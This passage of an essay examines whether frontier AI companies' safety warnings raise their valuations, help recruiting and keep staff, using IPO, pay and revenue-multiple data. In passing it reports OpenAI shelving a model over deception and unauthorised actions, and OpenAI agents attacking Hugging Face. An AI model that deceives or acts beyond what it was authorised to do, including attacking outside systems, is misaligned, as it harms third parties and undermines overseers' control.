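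Safety was probably not the whole explanation. Ma recalls that the New York Times reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards an IPO in 2027. One of its main considerations was SpaceX, whose shares had jumped after its IPO and quickly tumbled. War with Iran was also unsettling the markets. These are ordinary commercial reasons to wait, and OpenAI had them months before the September warnings. Altman may have had both kinds of reason, but safety is the more flattering one to give a reporter.

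Berkowitz and Phifer thought the decision put pressure on Amodei, who, the day after Altman's interview, had asked the industry to develop AI more slowly. Anthropic listed its shares two months later anyway. Slower development doesn't strictly require a company to put off selling shares, but an executive who expected a long slowdown might have found it awkward to promise investors growth at that time.

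### Whether the losses bought credibility

| Episode | Loss | Recovered? | What the caution concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Claude, 2022 | Unknown sales | Probably | A race between AI companies |
| OpenAI's board fires Altman, 2023 | $86 billion share sale at risk | Yes, within months | Altman's honesty, partly about safety |
| Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled customers, 2025 | Several hundred million dollars | Not from those customers | National security |
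| Anthropic refuses Pentagon terms, 2026 | Billions, by its own account | Partly, in court | Weapons and surveillance |
| OpenAI slows Astra, 2026 | Not published | Mostly, as the model came out in September | Cyberattacks |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Not published | Mostly, through a successor | Deception and unauthorised actions |
| OpenAI postpones its IPO, 2026 | A delay for shareholders | Not yet | Safety, according to Altman |

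A critic can accept every loss in the table and still think that warnings make companies money overall. People believe a company more readily after it has suffered for its principles, so losing billions might have given Anthropic a reputation that later helped it sell $81.3 billion of shares.

For this to be a strategy, though, the company has to see the loss coming and choose it. Anthropic foresaw and chose the loss of its Chinese-controlled customers. It also knew about the Pentagon's threat, but the government had never before used such a label against an American company, and Anthropic could not have known how many other customers would be scared off or which judges would hear its case. OpenAI didn't choose to have its agents attack Hugging Face. In 2023, its directors chose to fire Altman but clearly didn't foresee that almost the entire staff would side with him.

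An unplanned loss can still make a company more believable, since outsiders judge what it did under pressure, not what it intended. The Pentagon dispute gave people a reason to think that Anthropic keeps its word. But refusing to help with surveillance is no evidence that Anthropic's technology is powerful enough to be worth a fortune, which is what people must believe for Ng's mechanism to work.

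OpenAI's slowdown over Astra fits his mechanism much better. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model rated "critical" can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is both a reason to delay the model and an impressive claim about what it can do, and the delay made the claim more believable. Of the cautious acts in the table, this one is the most likely to have helped advertise a product. But the customers who filled OpenAI's servers in September could judge the model by using it.

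## Recruiting and keeping researchers

Frontier companies compete for the small number of people who know how to train the best models. If talk of world-changing AI persuades some of them to join for less money, or to stay when a rival offers more, the company saves money and improves the product that investors are paying for. Researchers may also take such talk more seriously than investors do, because they would be building the AI that the warnings are about.

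### A mission as part of the pay

Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher can earn $1 million a year at a company whose aims mean nothing to her. If she values working on safe AI at $300,000 a year, she should accept anything above $700,000 from a company that lets her do it. If she earns $800,000 there, a rival that doesn't offer such work has to pay more than $1.1 million to hire her away. Economists call this $300,000 gap in pay a compensating differential.

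The company saves this money only if enough researchers share her values. If it needs 1,000 researchers, pays them all the same and finds only 200 like her, it must pay $1 million each to attract the other 800, so she gets $1 million too. A mission should therefore lower wages most at a company small enough to fill every job with people who share its values.

Burbano (2016), in *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements*, tested whether people give up pay in this way. She advertised short online jobs and told some applicants about the employer's social responsibility. In one experiment, those applicants asked for 44 per cent less money. In the other, the average request fell only slightly, though the best workers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have wanted.

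A worker risks little by accepting low pay for a short job. *Work meaning and fair wages* (2025), a survey experiment in the Netherlands and Germany, found that only a minority would accept a lower wage for a job that did more for other people. On average, workers would give up considerably more pay for flexibility than for helping others.

The economist Scott Stern studied biologists, who are closer to AI researchers, by comparing the job offers each one received. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012) quotes his conclusion that "scientists pay to be scientists". The biologists wanted higher wages to take private research jobs, where they would have less intellectual freedom and less recognition from other scientists. They accepted lower pay for the chance to do science, which an AI company can offer without mentioning danger.

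### OpenAI's first recruits

OpenAI's founders wrote frankly to each other about using the mission to hire people. On 8 December 2015, three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman a draft of the announcement and wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The draft described the pay as low compared with what others would offer, and expressed the hope that the goal and structure would matter more to the best researchers. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit.

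Some recruits did give up a lot of money. In February 2016, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote that Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 plus shares in Y Combinator worth about $260,000 by Brockman's valuation method. Zaremba therefore seems to have given up at least $700,000 in his first year. Andrew Tulloch, an engineer earning $800,000 at Facebook, was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut, and he stayed at Facebook.

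The founders relied on pay as well as the mission. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers. He told Musk that the team were "all motivated by the mission", and in the same message proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk answered "Let's go higher" when Brockman asked about pay again in February.

In his draft, Musk promised AI that would benefit humanity and spread power widely, and did not warn of catastrophe. OpenAI also promised to share its research. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous might use its work to build an unsafe system. But he thought sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" for the time being, "for recruitment purposes". This is unusually direct evidence that a frontier company took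 a public position partly to hire people, although the position was openness rather than a warning about AI's dangers.

OpenAI made the danger more prominent in its 2018 charter, where it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's case against OpenAI, accusing the company of betraying the mission that had attracted them, according to Fortune (2025). One of them, Todor Markov, called the charter a "smokescreen" for attracting and keeping idealistic staff. He had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he and the others were well placed to know why they had joined OpenAI.

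Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic, says Anthropic deliberately avoided this approach. The asset manager Natixis (2026) quotes him as saying that the founders didn't ask themselves what was "the most crazy, idealistic thing" they could say to recruit people.

### Who stays and who moves

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, published the best-known figures on retention. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80 per cent were still there two years later, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Engineers were also eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse.

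Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind is too small to be much evidence of its mission's effect, especially as DeepMind has used non-compete agreements to keep some of its British staff. SignalFire thought the lopsided movement of staff was partly to be expected when a fashionable start-up competes with a larger, older laboratory.

The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such people for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to roughly 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

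These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company grows, so they are a poor measure of loyalty. Suppose two laboratories have equally loyal staff: each starts the year with 1,000 researchers and loses 100. If one grows by 152 per cent, Anthropic's average yearly rate since 2022, it hires 1,620 people, or about 16 for every departure. If the other grows by 27 per cent, as DeepMind did, it hires 370, or fewer than four for every departure.

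Growth probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. If both grew in 2025 at their average rates, the ratios imply that Anthropic lost people equal to about 7 per cent of its starting research staff, and OpenAI about 21 per cent. These estimates are rough, but they are consistent with SignalFire's finding that Anthropic retains staff better than OpenAI does.

### Meta's offers

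In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to recruit researchers for its new superintelligence laboratory. Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Within weeks, at least ten OpenAI researchers had gone to Meta, including the three who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office, one of whom denied getting $100 million. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automated tally that nobody has reviewed, counts 41 publicly reported moves between laboratories since January 2025, 24 of them to Meta.

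Altman told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but OpenAI also gave out retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*.

Anthropic lost far fewer people. According to OODA Loop, Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta hadn't approached. He also said employees were staying anyway, according to the same source. At least one Anthropic engineer, Joel Pobar, went to Meta, where he had worked before.

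Neither Meta nor Anthropic has published how many people Meta approached, so the share of offers that Anthropic's staff refused is unknown. If Meta made 50 serious offers to OpenAI's staff and five to Anthropic's, then ten departures from OpenAI and one from Anthropic would mean that the two staffs were equally willing to leave. Anthropic's employees also had a financial reason to stay. The company's valuation roughly tripled between March and September 2025, so anyone who left that summer risked giving up unvested shares that were rising fast in value.

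Researchers who turn a company down sometimes join it later. By 2025, Tulloch, the engineer who had hesitated over OpenAI's pay in 2016, had co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati. The Wall Street Journal reported that he turned down an offer from Meta worth as much as $1.5 billion over several years. Meta disputed that description of the offer. Tulloch joined Meta that October. Meta also hired Daniel Gross, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence.

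### Building powerful AI or making it safe

A researcher might join Anthropic because it has some of the best models in the world or because it talks about making them safe. Most hiring data can't separate these attractions, because Anthropic offers both.

DeepMind's staff losses suggest that a company doesn't need to stress safety to attract researchers. In the year to August 2026, 25 per cent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, but 21 per cent went to Meta, whose leaders say much less about catastrophe. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, Anthropic and Mistral gained most as DeepMind's share of hiring fell, and Mistral's chief executive mocks talk of AGI.

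Researchers' stated reasons for moving mostly concern the work and the money. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about rivals' cash, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, low morale, and frustration at Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory and "were suddenly asked to build products". DeepMind had also made it harder to publish papers, which should make scientists want more pay, based on Stern's findings. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) also lists access to computing power and influence over what gets built. A recruiter told Axios that the motive was partly money and partly "some ego about changing the world".

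Lilian Weng's move is one of the clearer cases of attraction to power. She left Thinking Machines in July 2026, and The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had described recursive self-improvement as a way humans might lose control. Weng had cited her health and wanted a narrower role, so the subject may not have been her only reason.

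The Pentagon dispute comes closer to showing the effect of principle alone, because neither company's technology changed that week. Meyer recounts in *Mission as Management* that after OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon, the head of its robotics team resigned over it and a senior researcher announced a move to Anthropic. But these were two people, and the dispute was over weapons and surveillance, not AI catastrophe or near AGI.

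SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) names Anthropic's mission as its main advantage. SignalFire wrote the article with one of Anthropic's recruiters, who was unlikely to disagree. The article also reports that 88 per cent of people offered technical jobs accepted, compared with 95 per cent for sales and similar jobs. If the chance to make AI safe were the main attraction, technical candidates should have accepted more often, because they can do the most about it. But they probably also had better offers elsewhere.

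### People who leave, and people who never join

A company that recruits people with a promise can lose them if it breaks that promise. Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and 14 other researchers eventually followed him to Anthropic, according to Contrary Research. OpenAI's appeal to people worried about AI had therefore helped to staff its strongest competitor.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured. That promise would have helped OpenAI to hire researchers like Leike, but it also gave him a standard to judge the company by. On 28 May he announced that he was joining Anthropic "to continue the Superalignment mission", in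 a post collected in the writer Gwern Branwen's *‘Anthropic’ directory*.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI a month before Leike because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as it approached AGI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI later dropped the threat to take them. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on Anthropic's safeguards, resigned in February 2026, writing that he had seen how hard it was for people there to let their values govern their actions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon left the company that September, two months before his equity would have vested.

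These people evidently cared more about safety than about a good deal of money, but they were a small minority. In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave in support of Altman and against directors who had invoked the mission, at a time when a lucrative share sale was at risk.

Retention figures also leave out anyone who refuses to apply. In 2024 the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI safety, said it had lost confidence in OpenAI's priorities and was listing only the company's safety and security jobs. Nobody knows how many good researchers have stayed away from frontier companies because they believe the warnings. A warning that put off more researchers than it attracted would still look like a success in SignalFire's data.

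### Believers with shares

At Anthropic's offer price, the shares tied to employees' options and stock units had a gross value of $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). That is an average of about $44 million for each of its 5,300 employees. The typical employee has much less, because tax and the price of exercising options have not been deducted, and because early staff hold far more than recent hires. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more, according to Fore's *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026).

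An employee who accepts shares in place of salary is investing in the company, so a claim that AGI is near can attract recruits for the same reason it can attract a venture fund. Someone who expects Anthropic to build AGI should value its shares more and need less cash. But such claims can also make researchers more expensive. Axios reported that some researchers expect AI to take over much of their work and want to earn as much as they can before it does.

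The shares also make it hard to call these employees underpaid idealists. Anthropic was worth $4.1 billion in early 2023 and $1.5 trillion at its IPO. Even if new share issues had since halved each employee's stake, $100,000 of shares from early 2023 would have been worth about $18 million at the IPO. Early employees couldn't have counted on that, so some may have joined expecting a financial sacrifice. Recent recruits had much less reason to expect one. In August 2026, Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

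Amodei has reportedly worried that newer employees are joining for the money. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Another wrote that they admitted they would be unhappy and the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". The question is a poor test because candidates spend thousands of dollars on coaching and can learn what to say.

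Low pay might sort candidates better. In an experiment reported by CFO Dive, people choosing between an ordinary job and a lower-paid one with a bonus for mission-related work scored 19.6 out of 40 on performance, compared with 16.4 when the mission job paid above the market rate. Anthropic can hardly use this method while its shares are worth so much. It has also grown too large to fill every job with believers, and SignalFire (2026) finds that the mix of staff at frontier laboratories increasingly resembles that of large technology companies.

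The IPO may be a better test of why people stay. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35 per cent after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings. Many will then have enough money never to work again. Some will stay for reasons unrelated to safety, since a quarter of the workers surveyed in *What is Work For?* (2026) said they wouldn't quit even if someone replaced their whole wage. If Anthropic's safety researchers stay at a much higher rate than equally rich colleagues who work on making Claude more capable, that would be some evidence that people stay because they want to make AI safe.

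## Revenue or rhetoric: what explains the rise in valuations

Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to about $1.5 trillion at its IPO in November 2026. The argument that warnings of catastrophe caused this rise depends on the fifth premise, that their effect is large compared with the effect of revenue. One argument for this premise relies on the dates of an essay and a funding round.

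### Seventeen days

Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", a 20,000-word essay on the dangers of powerful AI, on 26 January 2026. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* points out that Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days later and argues that this was "not coincidental". The article calls the essay "a pitch deck too", arguing that describing AI as the most consequential technology in history both cautions the public and appeals to investors, and that a company that claims to be the responsible one also claims an advantage over its competitors.

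But Anthropic was already negotiating the price of that round before the essay appeared. On 7 January, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the investment firm Coatue planned to lead it. Particle.news' *Anthropic Signs Term Sheet for $10 Billion Raise* cited a CNBC report that Anthropic had signed a term sheet, a document setting out a deal's main terms, at the same price. Nine days after the essay, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) still gave that figure. The $350 billion excluded the new money, and the final valuation of $380 billion only added the $30 billion raised, so the essay did not raise the price.

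The round did grow from $10 billion to $30 billion, partly because Anthropic (2026) included in the $30 billion some of the money that Microsoft and Nvidia had promised separately. The $10 billion had excluded that money, which could total up to $15 billion. A critic could argue that the essay brought in the extra investors, but the Financial Times reported that investors had offered five or six times what Anthropic was seeking, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Closes $10–15 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation*.

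Anthropic's earlier rounds had also grown beyond the amounts first reported. It reportedly wanted $2 billion in early 2025 and raised $3.5 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025). That August, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears Funding at $170 Billion Valuation* (2025) put the expected size of a new round at $3 billion to $5 billion, and Anthropic raised $13 billion. That increase came nearly five months before Amodei published his essay, and it was about the same proportion as the increase in the February 2026 round.

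Anthropic's leaders warn about AI so often that it is easy to find a warning shortly before one of the company's funding rounds. If they gave one widely reported warning a month, the latest one before any round would be about two weeks old on average. Investors may also have learned little from the warnings in Dario Amodei's essay. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Any effect the essay had on investors could also have come from its near-AGI claim that AI would surpass humans "at essentially everything" within a few years, as Axios reported.

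Anthropic's announcements of its last three private rounds quote seven investors, none of whom mentions catastrophe or AGI. Philippe Laffont of Coatue praised the company's focus on coding agents and business customers. Divesh Makan of ICONIQ, which led the September 2025 round, came closest to giving a moral reason, saying he believed in the leaders' values and their ability to shape "the future of responsible AI". Anthropic chose these quotations for press releases, so they are weak evidence of investors' private motives, but if it thought fear attracted investors, it had little reason to omit quotations about AI's dangers.

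### Valuation and revenue, round by round

A better test than the calendar is to ask whether investors paid more for each dollar of revenue as time went on. Since a valuation equals the run rate times the revenue multiple, its growth splits into two parts:

growth in valuation = growth in run rate × change in multiple

| Date | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple | Valuation growth | Run rate growth |
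|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | About $1.3 billion | 47 | – | – |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | Over $5 billion | 37 | 3.0 times | 3.8 times |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | 2.1 times | 2.8 times |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | Over $47 billion | 21 | 2.5 times | 3.4 times |
| November 2026 (IPO) | $1.5 trillion | About $80 billion | 19 | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |

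The valuations and the middle three run rates come from Anthropic's announcements. The company gave no run rate in March 2025, but VentureBeat reported $1 billion for December 2024 and growth of 30 per cent in the following two months. The last run rate is an estimate for the end of October, from Sacra's *Anthropic*.

Revenue grew faster than the valuation at every step. Between the first and last rows, the valuation rose about 24-fold and the run rate about 62-fold, so the multiple fell by 60 per cent. If investors had kept paying 47 times the run rate, Anthropic would have listed at about $3.8 trillion.

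Companies choose when to publish a run rate, and Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic regularly includes one in its announcements. Multiples based on the revenue in its accounts are much higher but follow the same trend. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026), so investors in February 2026 valued the company at about 83 times its previous year's revenue. Revenue for the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, based on the nine-month figures in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026), so the multiple at the IPO was about 42.

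The last step is the least certain. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is $68 billion, not $80 billion, which would make the IPO multiple 22, slightly higher than in May. The multiple also depends on the share count. The $1.5 trillion valuation is "fully diluted", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), meaning it includes shares that employees and others may still receive. The $1.3 trillion valuation in Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) must be based on a smaller count, since the fuller one gives $1.75 trillion at that day's closing price. With the smaller count and revenue of $80 billion, the multiple at the offer price would be about 14.

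Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the research firm PitchBook, raises a different problem. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic counts everything the customer spends as revenue, including the cloud company's cut. Amazon and Google are also both shareholders in Anthropic and large sources of its revenue. Excluding the cloud companies' cut and all business from Amazon and Google might have reduced the May run rate to between $25 billion and $35 billion, which would raise the multiple to between 28 and 39. Anthropic would then look more expensive, but the trend would reverse only if the excluded revenue had grown much faster than the rest.

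Talk may have raised Anthropic's valuation even though the multiple fell. Multiples usually fall as a company grows, because it has less growth ahead of it, and Anthropic's might have fallen further without the talk. If investors would otherwise have paid 18 times the run rate in May, the talk added about $119 billion to the valuation. But talk can explain the valuation's growth only if its effect on the multiple also grew. If warnings raised the multiple by the same 10 per cent in March 2025 and November 2026, they would account for about $136 billion of the IPO valuation but none of the 24-fold rise.

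Rolfes's comparison of AI companies supports the critics' case better. He puts xAI's valuation at 78 times its revenue and Databricks's at 25 times. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has warned of AI catastrophe for years, while Databricks doesn't warn of it. However, xAI's $250 billion valuation comes from its merger with SpaceX. Musk controlled both companies, so outside investors didn't negotiate the price.

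### What a multiple of 20 assumes

Even at 20 times revenue, investors are paying mostly for sales that Anthropic hasn't made. Rolfes worked out what would justify the $965 billion of May 2026. He assumed that investors want a return of 12 per cent a year and that Anthropic's free cash flow, the cash left after costs, taxes and investment, grows by 3 per cent a year in the long run. If that cash flow reaches $120 billion in 2030, the company is then worth:

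$120 billion ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) = about $1.3 trillion

Discounted over four years, that is about $850 billion today. A cash flow of $135 billion gives about $950 billion, close to the price investors paid. Rolfes estimates that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to produce that much cash, which is at least seven times its revenue in mid-2026. He writes that no software company of this size has kept up such growth. If the required revenue rises in proportion to the price, Anthropic would need about $540 billion to $700 billion to justify the IPO valuation. For comparison, Amazon's revenue in 2024 was about $638 billion.

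Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2030, and the valuation changes in proportion to it. An investor who expects 10 per cent more cash flow should pay 10 per cent more, or nearly $100 billion at May's price. Claims of near AGI could therefore have a large effect on the valuation. Amodei spoke of creating "an age of miracles" in the IPO roadshow video, Inquisitr reported, and also said that Anthropic must manage the technology's risks carefully. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan. An investor who believed in either prospect would find $450 billion of revenue quite plausible.

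Rolfes's middle scenario values Anthropic at $550 billion to $875 billion, so investors in May valued it $90 billion to $415 billion higher than he did. Talk of AGI may explain some of that gap, but the gap also reflects every other reason for optimism, such as Claude's popularity with programmers. Doubters also had ordinary commercial reasons. Will Hobbs of the investment manager Brooks Macdonald found the IPO valuation "too rich", citing uncertainty about the size of the market and how well Anthropic could protect its position (Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

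High expectations have also proved right so far. The price investors paid in February 2026 was 27 times the revenue run rate at the time, but only about 8 times the run rate in late May. They could have reached that price by extrapolating revenue growth.

### Whether investors' money bought the revenue

Revenue and rhetoric are hard to separate as explanations. Anthropic needs computing power to sell answers from Claude, and it needed investors' money to get that power. If talk of AGI helped bring in the money, some of the revenue also depends on the talk.

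This can't be the main explanation for at least the growth of 2026, because most of the money was still in the bank. Mowshowitz found in the S-1 that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion, or closer to $30 billion if Kedrosky's lower figure for its cash is right. Customers were paying for much of the computing. According to Rolfes, Anthropic spent 71 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter and expected to spend 56 cents in the second.

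Even unspent, the money helps Anthropic buy computing. Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's count, and a supplier will more readily sign a large contract with a company that has $131 billion. The objection is also much stronger for the years before 2025, when Anthropic had little revenue and had to pay for its models with investors' money.

Some of the investors were also suppliers, which gave them a reason to invest that had little to do with revenue multiples or rhetoric. A chipmaker that invests in a customer gets some of the money back as orders. The money that Microsoft and Nvidia promised Anthropic was tied to its purchases of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips. According to Anthropic, $15 billion of the $65 billion it raised in May came from earlier commitments by hyperscalers. Oreskovic reported that seven partners, including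 Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares at the IPO price.

### OpenAI and Altman's changing tone

OpenAI's multiple also fell, though later than Anthropic's. The earlier figures here come from press reports and from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief.

| Date | Valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | At least $80 billion | About $2 billion | At least 40 |
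| October 2024 | $157 billion | About $3.6 billion | 44 |
| March 2025 | $300 billion | About $6 billion | 50 |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | About $12 billion | 42 |
| March 2026 | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 26–34 |
| November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $40 billion in August | At most about 31 |

Fortune (2026) dates the $852 billion valuation to March, and the run rates beside it are Rolfes's estimates. The last run rate comes from *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), in which Axios cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic may not measure revenue the same way. OpenAI's revenue had probably grown further by November, which would put its multiple below 31.

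From early 2024 to November 2026, OpenAI's valuation rose about 16 times and its revenue run rate at least 20 times. Revenue growth therefore accounts for the whole rise here too, except between early 2024 and March 2025, when the ratio of valuation to run rate rose by as much as a quarter.

Altman's tone had changed by then. In 2023 he often talked about danger. That May he told a US Senate committee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and proposed that the government license powerful models. Two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. By September 2024 he was writing that superintelligence was approaching and would bring prosperity, and in January 2025 he wrote about knowing how to build AGI. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous", and in June he published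 an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". His tone darkened again in 2026, when he called the next models "sobering", backed a slowdown and gave safety as his reason for postponing the IPO.

OpenAI's multiple was highest in March 2025, when Altman was promising AGI and saying much less about extinction than he had in 2023. It was lowest in 2026. If his warnings had raised OpenAI's share price, the multiple would more likely have been higher in 2023 than in 2025. The multiple seems to follow his near-AGI claims more closely, but six prices are too few to establish a link, and the later fall would be expected after so much revenue growth. Judging by the multiples of companies with quieter leaders, interest in AI generally was also rising in 2024.

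### ChatGPT as the simpler cause

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out the premises of the argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. One premise is that such talk increases hype and investment. They accept that investment in the industry rose, citing a report that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they write that "there is no evidence" that the talk caused the rise.

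Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and that the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. In that case, investment and warnings increased together because both followed from the same product. They also point out that some warnings don't portray AI as all-powerful. For example, a warning that people could use existing kinds of AI to design biological weapons gives investors little reason to buy shares in an AI company.

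Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in rebutting the claim that its warnings enrich AI companies. The institute has no obvious interest in defending the companies themselves, as Tegmark's attack on Anthropic shows. Regardless of anyone's motives, the dates support the argument about ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and Microsoft agreed to its $10 billion deal two months later, before both the call for a pause in March 2023 and the extinction statement in May.

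"No evidence" is a weaker finding than it sounds, though. The paper is a philosophical analysis that gives this point part of a paragraph, and it doesn't draw on pitch documents or investor interviews. ChatGPT also can't explain investments made before it existed.

### Money before revenue

The best case for a large effect comes from those years. A company without revenue has no multiple, so investors must be paying for the team, the technology or a belief about the future. Khosla and Microsoft both invested in OpenAI in 2019 on those terms. Anthropic earned its first revenue less than three years before February 2026, by its own account, so it had already raised $704 million in 2021 and 2022 without any. (Safe Superintelligence repeated the feat in 2025, and Rolfes lists its multiple as "infinity".)

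That $704 million is only about half of 1 per cent of the $141 billion Anthropic has raised, but it paid for the first version of Claude. Suppose there was a one-in-three chance (an invented figure) that nobody else would have funded the company if Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried hadn't been worried about AI. Their worry would then account, in expectation, for a third of the IPO valuation, or $500 billion, which is far more than a speech in 2026 could plausibly add.

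One in three may be too high. Amodei and his co-founders had helped to build GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, and ordinary venture funds might have backed them for that reason. Mistral raised €105 million when it was a month old, without warning of extinction. But that was in June 2023, when investors had already seen from ChatGPT how much a language model could earn. In 2021 a founder had to find investors who already believed that AI would become extremely powerful, and many of them were also afraid of it.

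These investors were concerned about catastrophe and wanted careful people to build AI, which is a real effect of that concern but not the one Ng describes. Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck was already aimed at a different kind of investor, and by the time Amodei published his essay in January 2026, the company's annualized revenue was about $9 billion.
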